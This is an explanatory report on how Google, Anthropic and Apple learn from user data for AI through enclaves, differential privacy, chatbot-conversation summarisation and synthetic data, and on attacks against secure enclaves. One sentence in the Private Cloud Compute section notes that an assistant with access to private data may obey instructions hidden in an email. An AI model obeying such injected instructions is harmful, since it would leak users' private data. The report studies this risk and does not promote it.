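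In October 2025 Google announced a system that does this, called "provably private insights". In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain that phones encrypt and upload some transcripts from users who have turned on "Improve for everyone". Gboard's setting of the same name is on by default, although "turned on" suggests that users choose it. Inside an enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with about four billion parameters, sorts each transcript into a category. Other software counts the categories and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy counts.

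*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user dictates a note about an insurance claim that includes a client's name, policy number, email and home address. The model reduces the note to a label such as "Reminder". If only a few recordings fall into a category, such as alien encounters, the system doesn't release that category.

The published epsilon is 1, and one batch can hold around 100,000 inputs. If each transcript counts towards one category, the standard noise would change a category's count by about 1.4 recordings, so a count of 2,000 would be almost exact. Google did not give a delta in the announcement, though it has put the configuration on GitHub.

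When one transcript can count towards several categories, the system has to limit how many, for the same reason that Gboard's phones clip their updates. The analyst can't look at the data to choose a sensible limit, so the system sets aside a random share of the uploads and uses the 83rd percentile of their category counts. This step needs noise too. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who mixes Alice's upload with 99 fakes, 82 of which fall into one category and 17 into two. The exact 83rd percentile would then equal the number of categories Alice's upload falls into, revealing whether it is one or two.

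Lagzdin and Ramage describe the epsilon of 1 as "user-level", but in Cheu and colleagues' technical account it applies to a single upload. The two descriptions are equivalent only if each phone uploads once in the period covered. Someone whose phone sent ten uploads would have a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 10. Google planned to let developers define the unit of privacy as, for example, one person's data for a week.

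Recordings also capture people other than the phone's owner. Someone who speaks in meetings that ten colleagues record could appear in ten uploads, and the setting that allows those uploads is on the colleagues' phones.

### Any question, with noise

The access policy fixes the noise and the number of times each upload may be used, but not the question the language model answers. Google supplies the model's instructions when the analysis runs and can change them often. Tandon's slides describe the arrangement as "Any prompt in", with noisy counts coming out.

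This is sound as far as differential privacy goes. Lagzdin and Ramage note that even a question written to single out one user would not reveal that user, because the noise covers whatever the model outputs. But their claim that "No other analyses can be performed on the data" is true only of the software, not of the questions Google can ask. Google could ask whether users sound frustrated, as its engineers suggest, or what share of recordings are job interviews or medical appointments. The policy limits what Google can learn about any one person but lets it ask almost anything about users as a group. Purpose limitation would have to come from elsewhere, such as the law or Google's own rules.

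Google also plans to use the system to improve its models. A second language model in the enclave can grade the summaries that Recorder writes on the phone. Lagzdin and Ramage write that this lets developers fine-tune the phone's model "based on real user interactions". Developers see the scores but not the transcripts. Before this, they would have had to rely more on synthetic test recordings, which may not resemble real ones. Gboard uses people's data more directly, because the enclave trains the model on what they typed.

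Lagzdin and Ramage compare their system with the traditional approach of logging transcripts on a central server, where a model classifies them. The enclave greatly reduces exposure because staff can't open the transcripts or reuse them for other purposes. But Lagzdin and Ramage present the traditional approach as what developers would normally do, and don't say that Recorder used it. If the transcripts previously stayed on people's phones, Google is now uploading a new kind of content and analyzing it with a model.

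### Summarising chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies face the same problem, except that the conversations are already on their servers. Anthropic addresses this by having its own AI read them, as *Clio* (2024) describes. The system extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, groups similar descriptions into clusters, and writes a summary of each cluster for staff to read.

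Clio protects privacy in several steps, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone could extract private information from Clio's summaries. The AI is told to leave out personal details. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A language model then rates each remaining summary from 1, for text with names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for text with only general details.

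These precautions make an accidental leak less likely, but they put no mathematical limit on what a summary can reveal about one conversation. Both the AI and the auditor may miss a detail. A minimum cluster size also works only if the conversations in the cluster are real. Cheu and colleagues describe this weakness in such thresholds in their own field, where an attacker can make a group look large enough by adding invented entries.

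Google's alternative is Urania, a system that uses differential privacy at each step (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Urania*). It clusters the conversations with a noisy algorithm, uses noisy counts to choose keywords for each cluster, and writes the summary from those keywords, so the summary is as well protected as the keywords. When Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a pipeline modelled on Clio, Urania leaked less information to someone trying to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data.

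Google has since used Urania on real users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyses conversations in which people asked for images from Nano Banana, Google's image generator and editor. Google restricts access to users' images especially tightly, and the researchers explain that they could not have looked at individual images or conversations. Urania gave them summaries of what people asked for. In earlier tests, evaluators had preferred its summaries to those of a system without the privacy protection.

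Clio and Urania both describe in words what people use a product for, which tells the developer more than a table of preset categories can. Neither produces training data, though a company can use the summaries to decide what its next model should do better. Neither requires new data collection, because the chatbot must already receive a conversation to answer it, but both expand how those conversations are used. In the Nano Banana study, the researchers say the alternative to a private analysis was to leave the conversations unread. Yew and colleagues warned about this opening up of untouched data, although here Google had already collected it.

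### What attestation proves

Google's enclave system depends on attestation. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key unique to that processor. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. Google publishes the source code and build instructions so that anyone can compile the program and check that its fingerprint matches the signed one.

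Meta has a similar system, and *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) lists the checks that phones make before uploading data to it. The fingerprint must match the published code, the enclave must have started with valid settings, and the key exchange that protects the upload must have taken place inside the enclave.

If all this works, the phone can verify which program will receive its data. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology that Google uses, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Somebody has to read the code to check that, and few phone owners will. Attestation also covers only the server. The software on the phone, which decides what to upload, may be part of an app whose code is secret, and Eichner and colleagues say that phones generally lack the hardware to attest it.

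A fingerprint also doesn't show where the program is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that a phone verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users.

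Once a phone has uploaded data, Google can't add a new program to the policy attached to that data. Google can, however, write a new policy for future uploads and publish it in the log. The phone checks that the policy is in the log and fits the phone's settings. The user doesn't approve each new analysis and has agreed, at most, to a general setting.

Eichner and colleagues accept that a malicious or careless policy author could leave people with inadequate protection. They argue that users and auditors could detect this because the policy is public. This is an improvement on servers that nobody outside the company can inspect. But detection comes after the fact, and it helps only if someone is watching the log and has the power to object.

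### When the enclave fails

Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from the threats their system guards against, partly because such attacks need "a very high degree of sophistication". That exclusion has become harder to justify. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven extracted secrets from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Weeks later another team published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with newer memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could extract the secret keys that chips use to sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines. Someone with those keys can make an unprotected computer pass for an enclave. The TEE.fail team also used the keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

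In September 2026 a team that included a Google researcher went further with *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an attack that uses a device built from about $159 of parts, which someone can install in a server in minutes. An attacker who also controls the machine's operating system can do the rest in software. The attack can interfere with protected workloads on both Intel and AMD chips. On Intel chips it can also read a victim's memory and forge an attestation, so that a rogue machine passes as a trusted one. The researchers suggest that the necessary access could be obtained by data-centre staff, someone who tampers with a server during delivery, or a government that compels the operator to cooperate.

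AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, rules out a fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. A proper fix would also be expensive. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the 2025 attacks work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and changing that requires new hardware.

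*TEE Anchor* also makes the main argument for not worrying too much, which is that the attack requires physical access to the machine and large cloud companies guard their data centres closely. This is reassuring about outside intruders, but less so when the company guarding the building is also the one the enclave is supposed to keep out. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes this point in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), where he calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

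Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, which gives a malicious cloud host full access to memory that AMD's SEV-SNP should protect and lets it forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports another with the same effects. These attacks matter more for Recorder than physical ones because Google ran its analysis on SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect against whoever controls the host's software. Updates can close some flaws of this kind, as Intel and AMD showed after an earlier KU Leuven attack in 2024.

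An insider might also learn something without breaking the encryption. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all at Google, found such leaks in their own system and described them in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026). When one enclave sends partial counts to another, the length of the encrypted message depends on how many different categories it contains. An operator who surrounded one person's record with fake ones could work out from the length whether that person had added a new category. The engineers now pad the messages by a random amount. They also propose a fix for a similar leak through memory use and list four other kinds of leak as open research problems.

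This weakens the claim that Google could not read people's recordings, though it is not evidence that Google has done so. Someone inside the company would have to deliberately attack its own servers, which is much harder than opening a log file, but the protection still depends partly on staff rules and locked doors.

Cheu and colleagues state that the system also assumes the chipmaker and Google are independent and don't collude. That is reasonable with AMD's chips, but Tandon lists Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, among the hardware that could run larger analyses in future. Google describes these machines as hardened against physical theft of data. If it used them here, Google would be vouching for the hardware meant to protect users from Google.

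### Adding cryptography to the enclave

Google's engineers have begun to reduce their dependence on the chips. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server can add the messages together without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise added, but not any individual message. The aggregation runs inside an enclave, so attestation still shows which software is in use. If the enclave failed, an attacker would find encrypted contributions and a noisy total.

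Google plans to use it first for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content. Developers will learn how well the warnings work, while the content stays on the phone.

The method only adds things up. In Recorder's case, a language model has to read each transcript in plain text, so only the hardware protects the transcripts. A phone could instead classify its own transcripts and send just the label through the new protocol. Cheu and colleagues considered classifying on the phone but rejected it because phones can only run smaller models and the work would slow them down. Yet the model they used in the enclave is small, and they hope to move to models with more than 20 billion parameters. Using larger models would give Google a stronger reason to upload what people say.

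## Apple: noisy statistics, synthetic emails and opt-in recordings

Google's newest systems upload people's data and rely on an enclave to protect it. Apple has mostly avoided uploading raw data. In June 2016 it announced that its devices would add noise to some usage data before sending it, so that even Apple could not tell what any one person had done. This is local differential privacy, the method used in the coin-flip survey. Apple has since extended it from emoji to emails. In September 2026 it also began asking customers for their recordings and text to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features.

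### What Macs sent to Apple in 2017

At first the statistics covered emoji, words missing from the dictionary, links that open a page inside an app, and lookup hints in the Notes app. Only people who had agreed to share analytics took part. Apple did not say what epsilon it used, only that it limited the number of submissions, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted what it had received.

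Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the figures from the software. They decompiled the code that added the noise and watched it run in a debugger while they typed emoji and misspelt words. They also read the noisy records in the Mac's database and the reports it prepared for Apple. To confirm which setting controlled epsilon, they edited it in the configuration files and checked that the noise changed to match.

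When someone picked an emoji, the Mac saved only a randomised version of that choice. Every 18 hours, a program selected some of the saved records, up to a daily limit for each kind of data, and put them in a report for Apple.

| Kind of data | Epsilon per record | Records allowed per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
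| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Each record on its own had a reasonable privacy guarantee. With an epsilon of 1, a change in a person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times more likely, but with an epsilon of 16 the factor can be almost nine million. Macs did not yet send links into apps to Apple, so their actual daily epsilon limit was 6. On iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, which could send one new word a day, the limit was 14.

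The allowance also renewed every day, with no lifetime limit per device. Someone who took part for 30 days could reach an epsilon of 480. Unused allowance carried over, so a person who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 noisy emoji records within two days, as long as they came from enough different language keyboards.

When Wired asked about the findings, Apple objected that the researchers had added together the epsilons of different kinds of data, which it said it did not link to one another. That is a fair objection to the daily total of 16, but it doesn't address accumulation over time. Emoji records alone would reach an epsilon of 30 in a month. Apple can't average away the noise if it can't tell which reports came from the same device, and Tang and colleagues left measuring this added protection to later research. But people would then have to trust Apple not to link the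 reports, and local differential privacy is meant to remove the need to trust the collector. Apple later published settings for these statistics, including an epsilon of 4 for each emoji report.

The study also found that Apple could loosen the limits without telling anyone. Apple doubled the allowance for new words between two releases of the same Mac operating system. A test version of iOS 11 raised the epsilon for an emoji record from 1 to 2 and the number of records per report from one to as many as ten. It also gathered noisy statistics on which websites people visited in Safari. Together these changes added at least 29 to the permitted daily epsilon. Apple did build in safeguards, such as a ceiling of 2 on the epsilon of any single record, which the code enforced even if someone edited the settings.

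The noise also didn't cover the reports' labels for data type and language, so Apple could see which features a device's owner used and in which languages.

Apple's noisy statistics expose far less than a log of everything people type, but there is no sign that Apple would otherwise have kept such a log. The study shows how easily a company can add new kinds of data once it has a collection system in place. By mid-2017, Apple had added iCloud and health data to the original four kinds.

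### Asking phones about Genmoji

Genmoji is part of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI tools that Apple introduced in 2024. It draws a new emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple wanted to test its models on typical requests, and in April 2025 it explained how it learns what people ask for.

Apple's server randomly picks some of the phones that share analytics and asks whether a particular fragment of a prompt has appeared on them. Some phones send the true answer, while others, at random, name a different fragment or report no match. The answers carry no internet address and no identifier that could be linked to an Apple Account. Apple counts the answers and corrects for the random ones.

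Apple adds enough randomness that a term can show up only if hundreds of people use it. The coin-flip survey shows why. If 100,000 phones answered that way, the estimate would typically be off by about 270 people, so a phrase typed by three friends would be lost in the error, but one typed by 5,000 people would stand out. This is also why local noise needs many participants, as the Gboard arithmetic showed.

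The threshold protects unusual prompts well, but a prompt common enough to be discovered can still be harmful. For example, hundreds of pupils at one school might type the same nickname for a teacher.

In the same post, Apple said it would extend the method to its other image tools, its writing aids, the feature that builds films from people's photos and the one that identifies things through the camera.

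### Choosing synthetic emails that resemble real ones

Polling works for short phrases because many people type the same ones. Hardly any two people write the same email, so to improve features that summarise messages, Apple instead uses real emails to choose among artificial ones.

A large language model writes a large set of messages on many topics without any information about users' mail. One example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Apple then converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones that share analytics.

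Each phone takes a small sample of its owner's recent emails, computes their embeddings and finds the closest synthetic message. It reports the match to Apple with noise added, as it does for Genmoji. Apple learns which synthetic messages phones chose most often overall, but not which one a given phone chose. Apple can use the most frequently chosen messages as training or test data, or make variations on them for another round. If the tennis message is chosen often, the next set might include one about soccer.

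Apple's generator is never given users' emails, so it can't memorise them as a generator trained on real records could. If the set held 1,000 synthetic messages, a phone's choice among them would convey about ten bits of information, roughly as much as two random letters of the alphabet, and the noise would reduce that further.

However, a phone's epsilon grows with each round it takes part in. Apple's announcement doesn't give an epsilon for the emails or Genmoji, or say how often a phone may answer. Without these figures, people outside Apple can tell how strong the guarantee is only by taking the software apart, as Tang and colleagues did.

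Both methods gave Apple something new to learn from. Its 2016 statistics had covered only emoji, single words, links and lookups. Genmoji prompts had not existed before, and the emails on people's phones now helped shape the data that trains and tests Apple's text features. Apple relied on its existing setting for sharing device analytics instead of a separate permission, so people who had turned it on years earlier to help with crashes and battery life could now be helping to improve email summaries. Many of the emails in the sample would also come from correspondents who had never seen the setting.

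Throughout this period Apple said it did not use its users' private personal data or interactions to train its foundation models. Apple (2026) repeated this in a January disclosure about its training data, and noted separately that it may use aggregated trends from people who share analytics. The two statements are consistent, since none of a user's words end up in the synthetic emails. But the claim was true only of the text itself, because users' emails influenced which synthetic text Apple chose.

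Other ways Apple collected data had no such protection. AppleInsider's *When you report bugs on iOS some content may be used* described a change that came to light in April 2025, just after Apple announced the email method. People who reported a bug in a test version of iOS apparently could not opt out of letting Apple train AI on the files they uploaded.

### Matching photos on the phone

Apple has also applied privacy techniques to photos, though not to train models. In 2021 it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Many cloud companies already scan for such images on their servers, where they can see the photos. Under Apple's plan, the phone would compute a code from each photo, and a cryptographic process split between the phone and Apple's servers would compare the codes with a database from a US child protection organisation.

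*Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) argues that the system met its own specification and still threatened privacy. Critics warned that attackers could fool the matching, that it could flag innocent photos, and that governments could turn it against political opponents. Apple paused the plan and then dropped it. In 2023 its director of user privacy said Apple could not have built the system "without ultimately imperilling the security and privacy" of its users.

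Apple's plan would have exposed less than scanning everyone's photos on a server. But it would have added a way to search people's own devices, and Apple could have searched for something else just by changing the database. The cryptography would have hidden innocent photos from Apple, but it would not have limited what a government might ask Apple to look for.

Enhanced Visual Search, added to the Photos app in iOS 18 in 2024, lets people search their pictures by landmark name. The phone picks out the part of a photo that may show a landmark, turns it into an embedding, and sends the encrypted embedding to Apple. The server compares it with a catalogue of places without decrypting it, so Apple sees neither the photo nor the match.

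This was on by default, and many users learned of it only around the start of 2025, when developers began writing about it. The exposure is small if the encryption works as designed. Still, Apple didn't ask users before their phones sent out data derived from private photos, although it required an opt-in for the much cruder noisy statistics. This case fits well with Yew and colleagues' concern that strong protection makes permission look unnecessary.

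### Private Cloud Compute and the new Siri

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The phone sends the request to a server, which answers it and keeps nothing. Apple designed the system so that staff have no special access to a running server, no one can single out one person's requests, and outside researchers can inspect the published software. Phones send data only to software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

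Under terms dated 14 September 2026, Apple may still record the approximate size of a request, which features it used and how long it took, but nothing about its content. People can turn on a log of the requests their device has sent.

Private Cloud Compute doesn't train models, so its data flow differs from that of the statistics, but it lets Apple give a model much more personal material. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, describes a June 2026 demonstration in which someone asked the new Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, wrote an invitation that included the recipe, and prepared to send it to a group chat. Such tasks require access to mail, photos, messages and calendars, which Apple had spent years walling off.

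Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the new Siri far more powerful, "at the cost of deeper access". Turning it on also merges it with the phone's search box, so a person who only wants to find an app uses Siri too.

Private Cloud Compute exposes much less personal data than a chatbot company that stores its users' conversations. But the old Siri could not carry out errands like the cookie invitation, so the more realistic comparison is with not processing the messages at all. By that comparison, the technique made it acceptable for Apple to process more personal data, some of it on servers.

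In June 2026 Apple extended the system to servers it does not own. Apple built its latest models with Google, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same guarantees there as on Apple's own hardware. The design uses Intel and Nvidia processors and a Google chip called Titan.

Researchers have already broken enclaves on Intel and Nvidia hardware by attaching cheap devices to servers. Apple has some protection against such attacks. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and it requires attestations from at least two independent manufacturers for the parts that could leak data. Apple also controls all the software. In the original system, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the buildings, so one advantage of the new arrangement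 is that no company controls every layer. But the people with physical access to the machines now work for Google, and a ledger does little to stop someone from tampering with a machine that is already listed.

Apple also said that the Google servers would get the full set of protections only gradually, over the summer. *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that some apps on the existing iOS 26 were already using these servers by early July. Apple added a prompt that asks permission before a feature sends data to Google's servers. The original Private Cloud Compute did not need one because it ran only on Apple's machines.

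Sullivan judged in June that, until outsiders could inspect the arrangement, people largely had to take Apple's word that it was secure. Apple has promised researchers the same access as before. Encryption hides the data from Apple and Google, but even a perfect enclave would not stop Siri from sending it to someone else. An assistant that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages may obey instructions hidden in an email.

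### The iOS 27 request for recordings

On 14 September 2026 Apple released the new Siri to the public with iOS 27. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that people who turn on the new Siri see a screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". The screen asks them to let Apple collect and use their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve Siri and Apple's foundation models. They can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

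An older Apple setting had already asked for the same material. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, that setting lets Apple store what people say and type to Siri, Siri's replies and the device's approximate location. Apple may keep this data for up to two years, and may keep the small part that reviewers examine for longer. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio, but reviewers may also see details such as the names of a person's contacts. The records carry a random identifier that changes several times an hour, rather than an Apple Account.

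The older setting covered Translate as well as Siri and Dictation, though people often describe it as serving only the last two. Apple could use the transcripts to tune its search, voice control and speech recognition models, but the setting did not name foundation models. The new request therefore changes the purpose but not the kind of data, as Miller also points out.

In January 2025, Apple said that it kept Siri recordings only from people who opted in to improve Siri, and used them "solely for that purpose" (Apple, 2025). As late as June 2026, Apple stated on its machine-learning blog, without exception, that it did not train foundation models on users' private data or interactions. The German news site MacTechNews reported in *Siri AI und KI-Training* (2026) that around the end of August Apple had added an exception for people who explicitly choose to help improve the models. The new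 screen reached the public two weeks later.

Apple asked for permission, and it seems to have created a separate setting for this instead of extending the old one. In October 2026 Apple's *Translation & Privacy* (2026) listed the two settings side by side. That respects purpose limitation better than adding emails to the analytics programme did. However, the MacTechNews article criticises how Apple asks. The button for agreeing is blue and prominent, while the one for refusing is grey, and "Not Now" suggests that the question will come back.

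It is also unclear whether employees or contractors will read the material. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Apple's new privacy policy mentions "review personnel" without specifying which they are.

### Did the privacy techniques prepare the way?

A critic could see a progression in this history. For ten years Apple told customers that it could learn from them without seeing their data. It gave the same assurance as it moved from emoji to image prompts to emails, and then it asked for recordings. By then people had reason to trust Apple, and some may have tapped the blue button because they assumed that noise would protect their recordings too. Yew and colleagues predicted this kind of effect.

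The recordings did not depend on the privacy-enhancing techniques. Apple already had an opt-in programme that collected the same data from Siri, and it could have widened the programme's purpose without ever gathering noisy statistics from phones. Nobody has published how many people agreed to the new request, or asked them what they believed they were agreeing to. Apple's reputation may have helped persuade people to agree, but there is no evidence of how much.

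The other explanation is that the techniques weren't good enough. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) concludes that Apple "realistically needs customer data" to make Siri work well. Apple has not said so, but the limits of its methods make this plausible. Matching synthetic emails can show that many people write about tennis, but not that Siri misheard a name, misunderstood a follow-up question or sent the wrong invitation. To correct such mistakes, a developer needs a single record of what the person said and what the assistant did in reply.

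This second account fits the facts better, except that ordinary consent did not replace the noisy statistics, which Apple's terms of 14 September still describe. Apple now uses the noisy methods to learn what people commonly do and the recordings to learn where its assistant fails.

The noisy methods still benefit people who choose "Not Now", since Apple can improve its email summaries without asking anyone for their emails. The techniques don't reduce data collection from people who agree. Apple removes the link to their account and takes steps to strip out personal details, but it still gets the text and audio, as it did under the older setting.

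The same permission may also cover more than it used to, because conversations with Siri have changed. The older terms let Apple store Siri's replies. If the new setting does too, and someone asks Siri what a friend wrote about a medical appointment, the stored reply could include the friend's message.

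## Synthetic faces in place of scraped photographs

Google used synthetic text to pretrain Gboard's models, and Apple used synthetic emails in place of its customers' real ones. Face recognition researchers have trained systems entirely on pictures of people who don't exist.

A recognition system converts a photograph of a face into an embedding, and it works if two photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings. To learn this, it needs photographs of many people, with many of each person in different light, from different angles and at different ages. Researchers took those photographs from the web. CASIA-WebFace, one of the most widely used collections, holds 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Its makers copied them from the film site IMDb without asking the people in them.

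### Why the photographs became hard to use

Most of these collections are no longer available from their original sites. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros et al., 2025), a review of 25 synthetic face datasets, also lists 16 datasets of real faces. Companies never released three of them, and the creators of ten others no longer distribute them. Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, with ten million pictures of 100,000 people, in 2016 and took it down in 2019 without giving a clear reason. Researchers still use copies of the withdrawn datasets that circulate online, although leading computer vision conferences now caution against it.

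The law also made it harder to collect new photographs of faces. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect it. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) discusses *Vance v. IBM*, a lawsuit under the Illinois law over IBM's "Diversity in Faces" dataset. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM had collected and shared their pictures without written consent, and the suit went ahead even though the pictures were already public. A developer who wanted hundreds of thousands of faces could not realistically get that many signatures.

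### Rendered faces and generated faces

Synthetic faces are made in two very different ways. In the first, computer graphics software renders them. Microsoft's DigiFace-1M starts from scans of 511 people who agreed to take part. The software varies the scanned faces and adds hair, clothing and accessories, producing 1.22 million images of 110,000 invented people. The images look artificial, but only the 511 participants supplied their faces.

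In the second process, a developer trains a generator on photographs of real people and uses it to produce new ones. Nearly all recent sets come from such generators, many of which were trained on scraped pictures, usually from CASIA-WebFace. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) instead used WebFace4M, four million celebrity photographs found through Google's image search. A less objectionable source is FFHQ, 70,000 Flickr pictures whose photographers chose licences that allow reuse, though these licences don't establish that the people pictured consented.

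Real faces also influence synthetic datasets through face recognition models. To draw the same invented person 50 times, the generator needs a description of that person's identity, and developers often get it from an existing recognition model. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) traced the training data of both the generators and the recognition models behind nine synthetic datasets. For one of them, IDiff-Face, the generator trained on the 70,000 Flickr pictures, and the recognition model trained on 5.8 million photographs from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but it still influenced IDiff-Face, which was published in 2023.

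Digi2Real combines the two processes by passing the invented people from DigiFace-1M through a generator trained on more than 42 million real photographs, most of them scraped. This made the faces more realistic and the recognition models trained on them more accurate, but the improvement came from the real photographs that rendering was supposed to replace.

### How accurate the resulting systems are

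Researchers usually measure accuracy by testing whether a model can tell if two photographs show the same person. Half the pairs match, so guessing scores 50%. *SteerFace* (2026), which introduces a new generation method, compares 19 synthetic methods with CASIA-WebFace on five such tests. These are the average scores for the real set, the best generated set and the rendered one.

| Training images | Origin | Number of images | Average accuracy |
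|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Scraped photographs | 0.49 million | 94.78% |
| SteerFace | Generated | 0.5 million | 93.72% |
| SteerFace | Generated | 1.2 million | 94.37% |
| DigiFace-1M | Rendered | 0.5 million | 83.45% |
| DigiFace-1M | Rendered | 1.2 million | 86.37% |

Models trained on generated faces are now almost as accurate as models trained on this real set, whereas a model trained on rendered faces makes about three times as many mistakes. The SteerFace generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, so its result shows that a developer can turn scraped photographs into a nearly equal substitute. With enough images, a substitute can do better than the original. The generator behind *VariFace* (2024) was also trained on CASIA-WebFace, and a model trained on six million of its images, about 12 times the size of the original set, scored 95.67%, against 94.70% for the real photographs.

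But CASIA-WebFace is small. On three of the five tests, a model trained on 17 million real photographs of 360,000 people scored 99.14%, while one trained on VariFace's six million synthetic images scored 97.22%, again making about three times as many mistakes. A company selling face recognition would use the larger real collections as its point of comparison.

To address the privacy problem of web-scraped faces, the DataCV Challenge (2025) set a stricter rule, barring any identity that appears in a public face dataset. *Hybrid Generative Fusion for Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Dataset Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which scored 84.37% with 10,000 invented people and 86.78% with 100,000. The paper gives no score for a model trained on real faces in the same tests, so the rule's effect on performance is unclear. The rule also applied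 only to the finished images, and the winning entry used Stable Diffusion and Vec2Face, two generators trained on pictures of real people.

Developers also need face images to set a recognition system's threshold, the similarity score above which it treats two pictures as the same person. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) tested synthetic faces for this purpose, with the European Union's new border system in mind. Apila used two synthetic datasets to set one threshold each, aiming for one false match in 100,000. On good frontal photographs of real people, one threshold wrongly rejected 0.2% of true matches and the other 5.9%. Results were much worse on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. Apila concludes that high-security systems still need checking against real data.

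Researchers who train only on synthetic faces normally still test on real ones, which leaves the privacy problem "only half solved", according to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo, 2026). They compared 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic test sets and seven real ones. The model rankings from the two best synthetic sets agreed with those from the real sets about as closely as the real sets' rankings agreed with one another. That is good enough for choosing between models, though Apila's results suggest it is not good enough for configuring a border gate.

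### When an invented face belongs to someone

A generator can reproduce people from its training photographs. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for such cases in six synthetic datasets. They used a recognition model to compare every synthetic image with every photograph that had trained its generator, then examined the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset by eye. They counted a pair as a leak only if several observers all agreed, and they excluded children's faces because both people and software confuse them. All six datasets contained leaks, including DCFace, whose makers had already deleted images that looked too much like the training photographs.

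That experiment proves that leaks happen but doesn't measure how often. Leaks are hard to count with software, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues showed in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. They first applied the usual method, which flags a synthetic image if its closest real photograph passes a matching threshold. They set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of strangers would pass. In all nine synthetic sets, at least 99.9% of the images matched someone in CASIA-WebFace and someone in WebFace4M, even where the developers had used neither collection.

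Chance matches explain most of this. If one stranger in 1,000 matches by chance, any new face compared with CASIA-WebFace's 494,414 photographs should match about 494 of them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this effect "phantom leakage".

Their replacement, Scaled Overlap, accounts for how much strangers naturally resemble one another. It matches each synthetic person with the most similar real person, and each real person with the most similar other real person. The score is the probability, out of 100, that a randomly chosen synthetic person is closer to their match than a randomly chosen real person is to theirs. A score of 50 means that synthetic people resemble real people no more than real people resemble each other.

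Six of the nine sets stayed below 50. IDNet scored 57.1 and SFace2 scored 68.5, both against CASIA-WebFace, and CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that five of the 55 images for each CemiFace identity were copies of real photographs, but the score was still about 89 without them. CemiFace scored only 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace, the dataset its generator was trained on, so the worst leak came through the photographs used to describe identities.

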